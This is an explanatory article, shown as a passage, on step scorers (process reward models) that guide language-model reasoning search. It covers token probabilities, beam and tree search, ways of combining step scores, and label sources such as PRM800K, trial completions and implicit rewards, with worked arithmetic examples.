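# Step scorers for language model search, and how to train them from unlabelled text

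## Reasoning in steps and the job of a step scorer

A step scorer is a model, or a combination of models, that assigns a number to one step of another language model's written reasoning. Language models can work through a problem in sentences, and at each point many different sentences could come next. A search program can sample several of them, score each one with the step scorer, and continue from the best. Most step scorers learn from worked solutions in which a person or a program has marked steps or final answers as right or wrong. Others learn from text without such marks, which is much easier to find, though it is less obvious what a scorer could learn from it. In *RATIONALYST*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Johns Hopkins University built a system of this second kind, largely from web documents.

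### Probabilities over text

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could follow. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network first produces a raw number for each word, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

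$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of word $i$ and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. With $\tau = 1$ and logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" get probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

To produce text, a program picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), it produces the same text every time. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" comes up about 44 times in 100 and "your" about 15. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so one different draw near the start can lead to a quite different sentence. Temperature controls how much the samples vary. At $\tau = 0.5$ the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at $\tau = 10$ the four words are almost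 equally likely. A search program gets several candidate steps by sampling several times from the same point in the text.

The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. In the textbook's example "the" has probability 0.77 once "all" is there, so the phrase "all the" has 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Products of hundreds of such factors become inconveniently small, so researchers take logarithms, which add. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) has the standard form, here written for a passage $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that follows some context $c$:

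$$\log P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

For "all the" this gives −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08 in natural logarithms. No term can be above zero, so a log-probability nearer zero means more likely text, and long passages tend to score lower than short ones because they have more terms. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tried the common correction of dividing the sum by the number of tokens.

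### One bad step

Researchers call written working of this kind a chain of thought. Jiang and colleagues use a school problem in which Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find how many she sells altogether. The working takes two steps. First, she sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips in May. Second, she sold 48 + 24 = 72 clips altogether.

Now suppose the model samples a different first step: "Natalia sold 48 × 2 = 96 clips in May." The next step will probably be "48 + 96 = 144". The addition is correct and follows naturally from the first step, but the answer is wrong because the model computes its probabilities from a text that now contains a false figure for May. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) states that "solutions that veer off-course quickly become unrecoverable."

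That describes the models of 2021 fairly well, but more recent reasoning models write much longer working and sometimes go back and correct themselves. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts what happens after a planted error into three types: the model carries on with correct reasoning as though the error were not there, corrects it openly, or follows it to a wrong answer. A bad step therefore doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, but it can make one much more likely. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct conclusions that models had written for competition mathematics problems, deleted the sentences that gave the answer away, and fed the rest back as the first step of a new attempt. They also made an altered version, in which they shifted the correct answer by 1 or by 10 wherever it still appeared. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model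 reached the correct answer 94.8 per cent of the time from the unaltered version and 28.5 per cent from the altered one.

What counts as a step is a matter of convention. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained its model to put each step on its own line. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) split solutions at blank lines. For part of their work, Liao and colleagues started a new step wherever the model wrote "Alternatively", which produced much larger steps.

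### Generator and scorer

Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, divided the work between two models. The generator wrote 100 complete solutions to each problem. The second model, the verifier, estimated the probability that each solution was correct, and the program returned the solution with the highest probability. They kept the models separate to limit the generator's training and prevent overfitting, though they thought one model could in principle do both jobs. Later papers call the generator a policy or an agent, and the scorer a verifier or a reward model. The division is the same when the scorer rates single steps instead of complete solutions.

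Choosing between steps is a different problem from choosing between finished answers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the generator gets each one right with probability 0.8, whatever came before. A complete solution is then right about 11 per cent of the time ($0.8^{10}$). If the generator writes four complete solutions, the chance that at least one is right is about 37 per cent. No method of choosing among the four can succeed more often than that, because sometimes all four are wrong. Coverage is the share of problems in a set that have at least one correct solution among those generated.

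The same forty steps produce a correct solution more often if the generator writes four candidates at each of the ten points and the search keeps a correct one whenever there is one. All four candidates at a point are wrong 0.16 per cent of the time ($0.2^4$), so the finished solution is right about 98 per cent of the time.

This assumes a faultless scorer. If the search ends up on a correct step only nine times in ten, the chance that all ten steps are correct falls to 35 per cent, slightly below what a faultless choice among the four finished solutions would give. A step scorer also has less information than a scorer of finished solutions. As *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out, during a search the score must come from the prefix alone, meaning the question and the steps so far. A finished solution has a final answer, which a program can compare with other final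 answers.

### What a scorer has to beat

Two simpler methods work on finished solutions, and a step scorer is worth having only if it improves on them.

Best-of-N means writing N complete solutions and keeping the one that the scorer rates highest. A step scorer can also rate complete solutions, given a rule for combining its step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, and also try taking the lowest probability.

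Majority voting does without a scorer. The generator writes many complete solutions and the program returns the most frequent final answer. Wang and colleagues introduced it under the name self-consistency, and write it as

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $i$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when that answer equals $a$ and 0 otherwise. If five attempts at the clips problem end in 72, 144, 72, 96 and 72, the vote returns 72. Their reasoning was that there are many correct routes to a problem's one right answer, while mistaken routes tend to scatter. The method fails when the generator has a favourite mistake, and it needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and, for the most part, single steps (two sound next steps rarely share their wording). But it requires no training and no second model, so it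 is an awkward opponent for anything that does.

The comparison must also use equal computation, because scoring takes computation that could have gone into generating more solutions for the vote. Leaving this out can easily overstate the scorer's benefit. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) criticizes the usual chart of accuracy against number of solutions for omitting the verifier's computation. How much this matters depends on the scorer. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) contrasts scorers that read a solution once and output a number with scorers that write a critique first. With N solutions and M critiques of each, the second kind requires generating N(1 + M) long texts, so eight solutions with four critiques each require forty.

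One rough common measure of compute is the number of arithmetic operations, about two per model parameter for each token processed. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) adds the parameters of the generator and verifier before multiplying by the tokens, so a scorer as large as the generator doubles the estimate. Counting tokens is simpler, but the result depends on whether tokens read are included along with tokens written. The verifier in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reads 71,628 tokens and writes 44,761 for an average problem, while one ordinary solution takes 795 read and 5,284 written. A fair comparison is therefore with a vote among 8 solutions if only written tokens count, or among 19 if read tokens count too.

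### Three things a score can mean

A step's score might be a judgement of correctness, a forecast of success, or a measure of how likely the step is as text. Papers do not always distinguish between these.

Correctness concerns the step itself. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. This definition becomes unclear after a first error, as with "48 + 96 = 144" above, which follows from a false premise. The paper therefore labels the whole prefix, and once a prefix is wrong, every continuation of it is also labelled wrong.

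A forecast of success is the probability that the final answer will be right given the question $x$ and the steps so far, $\Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$. It depends on which model finishes the solution, since a strong model can reach the right answer from a prefix where a weak one cannot. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that the useful quantity is how much a step changes this probability, which they call progress.

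The text-probability score comes from RATIONALYST. One model writes a rationale, a short statement of the implicit reason or aim that leads from the text so far to what comes next. A language model then computes the probability of each candidate step given the prefix and that rationale. In the clips problem, a rationale before the second step might be that it is time to add April and May. The calculation does not directly use the final answer or check whether a step is true.

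One candidate first step for Natalia's problem is "Natalia sold 48 clips in April," which is true but restates a fact from the question. Suppose the generator solves the problem eight times in ten when left to finish alone.

- As a matter of correctness, the step gets full marks.
- The forecast of success stays at about 0.8, because the step has told the generator nothing new. Progress is about zero.
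- The text probability depends on the rationale. After "the May figure is half the April figure, so work that out", a restatement of April is unlikely text and should score well below "48 / 2 = 24". After "begin with what the question gives", it could come out on top.

A search guided only by correctness would not favour the division over the restatement, and could keep adding true statements indefinitely. Lightman and colleagues saw something similar in an early phase of gathering labels, when they extended solutions one acceptable step at a time and many got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that made little progress. Their scheme labels a correct, easily checked step "positive" if it also moves towards the solution and "neutral" if it does not. This distinction is not always easy to make. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) separates "useful" steps from "mechanical" ones, which are correct but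 mostly carry out a computation, yet a good solution usually needs some mechanical steps.

A step's correctness can also differ from its chance of leading to a right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes wrong steps that score high because the generator later corrects itself, and correct steps that score low because it later makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues consider this a defect in any scorer meant to find errors. They would reserve the name process reward model (PRM) for scorers that assess the current step, and call those that forecast success value models. Setlur and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that the search is meant to find a right final answer, and that a generator may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one. Both positions seem reasonable for their own purposes. Gadetsky,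 Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, note that the term PRM is used in the literature for both kinds of scorer, so a reader can't tell from the name alone what the score means.

### The labelling problem

The three kinds of score need different training data. Teaching a model correctness directly requires competent people to mark solutions step by step, which is slow and expensive. Forecasts of success don't need human marking, but the usual way of producing them requires problems with known answers and many trial completions from each prefix, whereas text probability needs only text. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels from people, all on mathematics problems, while C4, a standard collection of web pages, holds 156 billion tokens. A language model can train on those pages without labels because, in Jurafsky and Martin's words, "the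 natural sequence of words is its own supervision". The pages don't mark which statements are true or which arguments are sound, so a scorer trained on them has to learn from how well one passage predicts the next.

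## How the search proposes, scores and keeps steps

A search program uses a step scorer in much the same way regardless of what the scorer was trained on. In the loop below, K is the number of candidate steps in each round and b is the number that the program keeps.

1. Start with the question as the only prefix.
2. Sample K candidate steps from the generator, K/b for each prefix. (In the first round all K continue the question.)
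3. Score every candidate, given its prefix.
4. If the candidates have reached final answers, or the rounds have run out, go to 6.
5. Keep the b candidates with the highest scores, join each to its prefix, discard the rest, and go back to 2.
6. Choose one final answer from the solutions that remain.

Real solutions differ in length, so a program also has to keep finished ones while it extends the others. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar loop on competition mathematics, with a limit of 40 rounds. *AgentRM* (2025) applies the loop to language model agents, where each step is an action. RATIONALYST also uses a similar loop, in which the score in line 3 comes from a generated rationale.

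Line 2 depends on the generator stopping at the end of a step, which can go wrong because of small formatting details. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024) ended each step at a line break. The standard formatting code for the Llama models it used silently deleted trailing line breaks, and the generator then wrote strange text in the following steps.

### From greedy search to best-of-N

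With b = 1, the loop is greedy search, because the program keeps only the best candidate in each round. With b = K, it discards nothing and each prefix gets one continuation per round. The generator therefore writes K independent solutions and the scores affect only line 6, which makes the loop best-of-N with N = K. Joo and Klabjan (2026) point out both limits in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. Values of b between 1 and K give step-level beam search, where the b surviving prefixes are the beam.

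The generator writes K steps per round at every setting, so b mainly controls how early the program acts on the scores. A small b puts more of those steps into promising prefixes but leaves fewer alternatives if they turn out badly. Joo and Klabjan note that one scoring error can make a greedy search fail, while a beam of b prefixes fails only when b errors happen together.

The term "beam width" has more than one meaning. Joo and Klabjan use it for the number of prefixes kept, while Snell and colleagues use it for the number of continuations sampled from each prefix. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by giving both numbers. Its search keeps 4 prefixes and samples 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each, so the scorer ranks 16, 32 or 48 candidates per round.

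### One search by hand

Suppose Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, at 3 dollars each, and the question is how much she earned. The correct answer is 216 dollars. The search below uses K = 6 and b = 2, with invented scores that predict success.

| Round | Prefix being extended | Candidate steps and scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | May: 48 × 2 = 96 clips (0.84); May: 48 / 2 = 24 clips (0.81); half of 48 is 24, so 24 in May (0.78); April: 48 × 3 = 144 dollars (0.74); April: 48 clips (0.62); May: 48 − 2 = 46 clips (0.12) | "96 clips" and the first "24 clips" |
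| 2 | 96 clips in May | 48 + 96 = 144 clips (0.55); May: 96 × 3 = 288 dollars (0.49); 96 − 48 = 48 clips (0.10) | None |
| 2 | 24 clips in May | 48 + 24 = 72 clips (0.93); May: 24 × 3 = 72 dollars (0.88); 48 − 24 = 24 clips (0.15) | "72 clips" and "72 dollars" |
| 3 | 72 clips in all | 72 × 3 = 216 dollars (0.97); 72 × 3 = 206 dollars (0.31); 72 / 3 = 24 dollars (0.08) | Finished |
| 3 | 72 dollars in May | 48 × 3 = 144, and 144 + 72 = 216 dollars (0.95); 72 + 48 = 120 dollars (0.22); 72 × 2 = 144 dollars (0.20) | Finished |

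In the first round, the scorer gives its highest score to a wrong step. A greedy search would have kept only that step and used its wrong figure of 96 clips in every later step. The beam also keeps the correct step, and by the second round higher-scoring continuations have replaced the wrong prefix.

Six finished solutions remain. The simplest rule, plain best-of-N, returns the solution with the highest score, whose answer is 216. Snell and colleagues instead add up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and return the answer with the largest total. Here that is also 216, with a total of 0.97 + 0.95 = 1.92. Hugging Face found that this weighted best-of-N consistently beat the plain version, especially with many solutions.

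The generator has written 18 steps and the scorer has made 18 evaluations, or K × T of each for a solution of T steps. Best-of-6 on three-step solutions also needs 18 generated steps, but only six scorer passes, one per finished solution. The generator can also write all six solutions without stopping, whereas in beam search it has to wait for the scorer between steps.

Eighteen evaluations take fairly little compute with a scorer that only outputs a number. The scorer in *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) writes out a check of every step before outputting a verdict, typically in 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. At that rate, the clips search would use 18,000 to 90,000 tokens to check eighteen short sentences.

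### Looking further ahead

A first step is hard to judge because most of the solution is still missing. Lookahead search has the generator continue each candidate for k more steps, scores the end of the continuation, and uses that as the candidate's score. Snell and colleagues used greedy decoding for these continuations to reduce the variation between them. Lookahead search with k = 0 is ordinary beam search.

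They count N × (k + 1) generated steps per round, where N is the number of candidates. With k = 1, the clips search would need up to 36 generated steps instead of 18. It would actually need 30, because the third-round candidates have already finished and need no continuation.

*GPRM* (2026) looks ahead all the way to the final answer in a greedy search with eight candidates per step. The generator completes the solution from each candidate, and the scorer judges the candidate step together with the text that follows it. The search keeps one step judged correct and repeats the process from there. For a ten-step solution, the generator writes 80 steps in the first round, 72 in the second and so on, for a total of 440, compared with 80 in a greedy search without lookahead.

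### Separate beams

In the clips example, both prefixes that survived the second round came from the same first step. The Hugging Face team noticed this in their own search trees too. One highly scored step could fill the whole beam with variations on a single approach, which is harmless when that step is right.

Their remedy was Diverse Verifier Tree Search (DVTS), which divides the budget into independent greedy searches. With six candidates per round and three per search, two searches run side by side, and each keeps its best candidate regardless of the other's scores. If "96 clips" and "24 clips" had fallen into different searches, both would have survived to the end, probably reaching 432 dollars and 216 dollars respectively. Half the computation would have gone to a mistake, but no single score could have eliminated the correct line. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model,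 beam search did better at small budgets and DVTS at large ones, which seems natural, since splitting a small budget leaves each search with very few candidates.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Unlike beam search, which never returns to a prefix it has discarded, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps the whole tree of steps and can go back to any part of it. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes four phases that the search repeats until its budget runs out.

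- **Select.** Follow the tree from the question down to a leaf, favouring steps with high values but sometimes trying neglected ones.
- **Expand.** Sample new steps from the generator and attach them to that leaf.
- **Rollout.** Let the generator continue from a new step to a final answer.
- **Backpropagate.** Score the finished solution, then update the average score and visit count of every step on the path back to the question.

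A common selection rule picks the step $i$ with the largest value of

$$\bar{v}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{v}_i$ is the average score of the solutions that passed through step $i$, $n_i$ is the number of visits to it, $n$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $c$ sets the weight on exploration. A step with a mediocre average but few visits eventually gets another try.

Snell and colleagues regard their lookahead search as MCTS without the random exploration. They argue that exploration is mostly useful for learning how valuable each position is, which a trained scorer already estimates. This is persuasive only if the scorer is reliable on unfinished solutions. The MCTS of Cinquin and colleagues doesn't depend on that reliability because it uses only the scores of finished solutions, but it must generate a great many of them.

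They measured that price with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator on 23 sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Candidates per step | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 6 | 56 |
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 82 |
| Greedy search | 20 | 187 |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes kept | 24 | 202–210 |
| Greedy best-first search | 8 | 652 |
| MCTS | 8 | 894 |

Token use in greedy search, beam search and best-of-8 depends on the number of candidates, and each method used about 8 to 10 million tokens. MCTS used almost eleven times as many tokens as best-of-8 but was not significantly more accurate. Greedy best-first search extends the highest-scoring unexpanded prefix in the whole tree, so it can keep jumping back to short prefixes, and it reached a final answer only 53 per cent of the time.

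K doesn't have to be fixed in advance, either. Cinquin and colleagues also tried a greedy search that decides after each batch of candidates whether to sample more. If $m$ is the best score so far, $f$ the unknown score of the next candidate and $c$ the cost of sampling it, the program continues as long as

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, f - m)] > c$$

It estimates the left side from the scores already obtained at that point. The two versions tested averaged 70.5 and 71.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.6 per cent for greedy search with six candidates every time.

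### Two designs from 2023

Early step-level searches often mixed a correctness score with the generator's own probability for the step. Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, started from the observation that a generator may give a wrong next step a much higher probability than the right one. What the search wants is a step that is likely given that it is correct. By Bayes' rule, for a question $q$, prefix $r$ and candidate $s$,

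$$P(s \mid q, r, \text{correct}) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(s \mid q, r) \cdot P(\text{correct} \mid q, r, s)$$

They trained a second model, the discriminator $D$, to stand in for the logarithm of the last factor. Taking logarithms and adding a weight $\beta$ gives the score that GRACE uses:

$$(1-\beta)\log P_{\text{LM}}(s \mid q, r) + \beta\, D(q, r, s)$$

Suppose a wrong step has log-probability −2 and discriminator score −1, and a correct one has −5 and 3. With $\beta = 0.2$, the wrong step ranks higher, with a combined score of −1.8 against −3.4. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 puts the correct step ahead, with −1.0 against −1.5. The search is greedy, so it keeps only the top candidate before sampling again.

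To get training data for the discriminator, Khalifa and colleagues sampled about 100,000 solutions with wrong final answers for each task and aligned each with a correct reference solution, using a sequence-comparison algorithm from biology. Each point where the two solutions diverged gave them a correct and an incorrect next step for the same prefix. They then trained the discriminator to score the correct step above the incorrect one by a set margin. This method requires correct worked solutions but no labels for individual steps.

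On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the small fine-tuned model FLAN-T5-Large scored 26.9 per cent with greedy decoding and 34.3 with GRACE. Ranking candidate steps by log-probability alone ($\beta = 0$) gave 27.5, so nearly all the gain came from the discriminator. A majority vote over 40 ordinary solutions scored almost as well as GRACE, at 33.3. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, a vote over 20 solutions scored 20.7, compared with 16.2 for a single GRACE solution. Voting over GRACE-guided solutions raised the LLaMA score to 30.9, which suggests that the two methods correct different mistakes.

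Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, did without a trained scorer. They asked the generator itself, in a separate prompt, a multiple-choice question about whether the latest step was correct, and took the probability of the option meaning "correct" as a confidence $C$. The score of a prefix multiplies over its steps:

$$\mathcal{E}(s_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} P_{\text{LM}}(s_i \mid x, s_{1:i-1})^{\lambda}\; C(s_i)^{1-\lambda}$$

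Here $x$ is the question with its prompt and $\lambda$ balances the two parts. The program draws the prefixes it keeps at random, without replacement, with probability proportional to $\exp(\mathcal{E}/\tau)$. For two prefixes scoring 0.84 and 0.62, the better one is about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn first at $\tau = 0.5$ and nine times as likely at $\tau = 0.1$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary beam search, which keeps the prefixes with the highest scores. Xie and colleagues also allow $\tau$ to shrink from round to round, so that the search varies more at the start and random choices do less damage later.

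When OpenAI's Codex model wrote the steps as lines of a Python program, the method solved 80.2 per cent of GSM8K using 27,700 tokens per problem. A single unguided program solved 72.0 per cent using 300 tokens, and a majority vote over unguided programs solved 80.4 per cent using 7,400. The search did better against the vote in a setup with Llama 2 where it used fewer tokens, scoring 46.1 per cent with 12,600 tokens while the vote scored 41.8 per cent with 13,900.

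### From step scores to a solution score

To rank finished solutions in line 6, the program must combine each solution's step scores into one number. It can use their product, their minimum or the last score. The right choice depends on what the scorer has learned to predict.

If each score is the probability that one step is correct, the product of the scores estimates the chance that every step is correct, and the minimum is the score of the step most likely to be wrong. The last score is a poor measure of the whole solution because it covers only the last step. If a solution's scores are 0.98, 0.10, 0.97 and 0.95, its second step is very likely wrong, but its last score is still 0.95.

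When step scores are forecasts of success, taking their product or minimum can penalise a solution for early uncertainty that its later steps have resolved. Suppose one solution has forecasts of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, and another has 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The last forecast already takes the earlier steps into account, and it is higher for the first solution. Yet the second solution has the higher product, 0.36 to 0.31, and the higher minimum, 0.7 to 0.5.

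Zhang and colleagues made this argument and tested it. For scorers trained on forecasts from trial completions, choosing solutions by their last score worked better than using the product or minimum. The product and minimum worked better for scorers trained on the judgements of people or of another language model. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) similarly reports that the last score did poorly for a scorer trained on human step labels and much better for one trained on automatic forecasts. Snell and colleagues, whose scorer also learned from trial completions, found the last score best and suspected that a difference in training labels explained why earlier work had preferred the minimum.

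Some scorers are much less sensitive to how their step scores are combined. Cinquin and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter scorer released by Zhang and colleagues, which was trained on labels supported by both trial completions and a judging model. In best-of-8, using the last score gave 72.7 per cent accuracy, the minimum 72.2, the average 72.1 and the product 72.0. These four did not differ significantly. Only the maximum (68.8) and the sum (67.6) were clearly worse. The maximum ignores every step except the highest-scoring one, and the sum favours longer solutions.

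The unsupervised scorer of Gadetsky and colleagues, uPRM, is another case where it hardly matters. In an appendix they compare the last score with the product in best-of-8, averaging accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks:

| Generator | Last score | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1 | 42.1 |

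They chose the last score for their other experiments, but the gap reaches one point only for the smaller Llama model, and results on individual benchmarks often varied by about that much between runs. Since uPRM is meant to judge correctness, the argument above suggests that the product should do better. It may not do so because uPRM's prompt tells the model to mark every step after the first error as wrong. If the scorer follows that instruction, scores stay low from the first error to the end of the solution, so the last score already contains much of the information the product would add.

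## Scorers trained from labelled solutions

Step labels still come mostly from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations, according to *LeanPRM* (2026). Some methods need fewer labels, in some cases only one per solution that marks it right or wrong.

### Labels from people

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues hired people to judge solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written for 12,000 competition mathematics problems. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one route. For the main phase, OpenAI admitted only people who agreed with its researchers on at least 75 per cent of 30 test questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions.

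Labellers' time was limited, and a solution with an obvious mistake teaches a scorer little. The researchers therefore showed people mostly solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current scorer, which they retrained between rounds of labelling. In a smaller simulation, where a large scorer supplied the labels instead of people, this selection made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels collected without it.

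Labelling stopped at the first wrong step. For a solution of $T$ steps, let $r_t$ be the scorer's probability that step $t$ is correct, and let $j$ be the position of the first error, with $j = T+1$ if there is none. Gadetsky and colleagues give the usual training objective for such data, which is to maximise

$$\log p(j) = \sum_{t<j} \log r_t + \mathbb{1}[j \le T]\,\log(1 - r_j)$$

at the position that the labeller marked. Suppose a scorer rates three steps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. It then gives a first error at step three a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, and a faultless solution 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. Steps after the error don't enter the formula at all, so nobody has to decide whether correct arithmetic on a false figure counts as correct.

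The step-trained scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 held-out problems, clearly more than a majority vote did. A scorer trained only on final answers barely beat the vote. On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions to each, the step-trained scorer reached 72.9 per cent, the answer-trained scorer 63.8 and the vote 61.3. Language models can now solve such problems easily, but *ScalePRM* (2025) still describes PRM800K as the most widely used dataset of its kind.

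### Labels from trial completions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labeller with a program. Their method needs a problem whose answer $a^*$ is known and a solution split into steps. After each step, a model called the completer continues from that prefix to a final answer $N$ times. These trial completions, or rollouts, produce answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and two possible labels for the step:

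$$y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

In the simpler clips problem, Natalia sells 72 clips in all. This example uses $N = 8$ and invented outcomes. After the correct step "May: 48 / 2 = 24", seven completions end in 72 and one contains an addition error. The soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1. After the wrong step "May: 48 × 2 = 96", seven completions end in 144, and the eighth recalculates May from the question and ends in 72. The soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is 1, the same as for the correct step.

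Soft labels rank this pair correctly, but they can give a sound step a low score. If the completer solves an olympiad problem from a sound opening step only once in eight attempts, that step also gets 0.125.

Sampling more completions makes a hard label more likely to mark a wrong step as correct. If the completer recovers from a certain wrong step one time in ten, the chance that at least one completion succeeds is 34 per cent with four attempts and 57 per cent with eight. *Math-Shepherd* compared its labels with human labels on 160 steps. Hard labels agreed with the human ones 86 per cent of the time at $N = 4$ and less often at larger $N$, apparently because of false positives. Soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones as $N$ grew. Even so, scorers trained on the two kinds did about equally well, and the main experiments used hard labels with $N = 8$.

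With 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the resulting scorer reached 47.0 per cent on the same 500 competition problems, compared with 45.4 for the vote and 45.3 for an answer-trained scorer. It also beat a scorer trained on PRM800K, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the automatic dataset was four times as large and its solutions were more like the ones the scorer had to score.

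The method avoids human labour but uses a lot of computation. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) count 80 completions for one ten-step solution with $N = 8$. Researchers still use the method, including outside mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels steps towards a software test by comparing each prefix's success rate with that of the prefix before it. The researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and changed 46.

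### Rollout labels against other labels

Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels by training a 7-billion-parameter scorer on each. One source was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that judged every step of the solutions. They used ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, to measure how well each scorer found errors. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions that contain an error and accuracy on solutions that don't.

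| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The two measures put the sources in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to best-of-8 counting only the final answer, which generators often get right through faulty steps. A scorer that correctly gives such a solution a low score can do worse on best-of-8 as a result. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers but faulty steps, a scorer trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the error 3.8 per cent of the time, against 38.2 per cent for one trained on PRM800K. The best-of-8 column is also weak evidence, since the three results lie within a point of each other and a plain majority vote got 66.2.

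The remedy was consensus filtering, which kept a solution only if the trial completions and the judging model placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40 per cent of the data. A scorer trained on the remaining data found errors about as well as one trained on the judging model's labels for the whole set. This makes sense if the two methods tend to go wrong for different reasons. A completion can reach the right answer by luck after a bad step that the judging model would catch, and the judging model can accept a plausible step from which no completion succeeds.

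Hard and soft labels performed about the same on unfiltered data, but hard labels were much better on filtered data. Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter hard labels, which required more of the eight completions to succeed, and performance fell as the threshold rose. This is surprising, because one lucky completion can easily get a wrong step labelled correct, but a stricter rule would also label many correct steps in difficult problems as wrong.

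The released 7-billion-parameter scorer reached 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the much larger model that judged its training data reached 61.2. In best-of-8 selection, the scorer beat majority voting by 1.4 points.

### Final answers as the only labels

Yuan and colleagues do without step labels. They start from two copies of one language model, keep the first fixed as a reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train the second, $\pi_\theta$. The score of a complete solution $y$ to a question $x$ is

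$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale (0.05 in their experiments). Training raises this score for solutions with a right final answer and lowers it for the rest. In one version, the logistic function $\sigma$ converts the score to a probability that the answer is right, and the loss for a solution with label $l$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is

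$$-\,l \log \sigma(r(y)) - (1-l) \log\big(1 - \sigma(r(y))\big)$$

The log-probability of a solution is a sum over its tokens, so the score of the whole solution splits into one score per step:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{1:t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid x, s_{1:t-1})}$$

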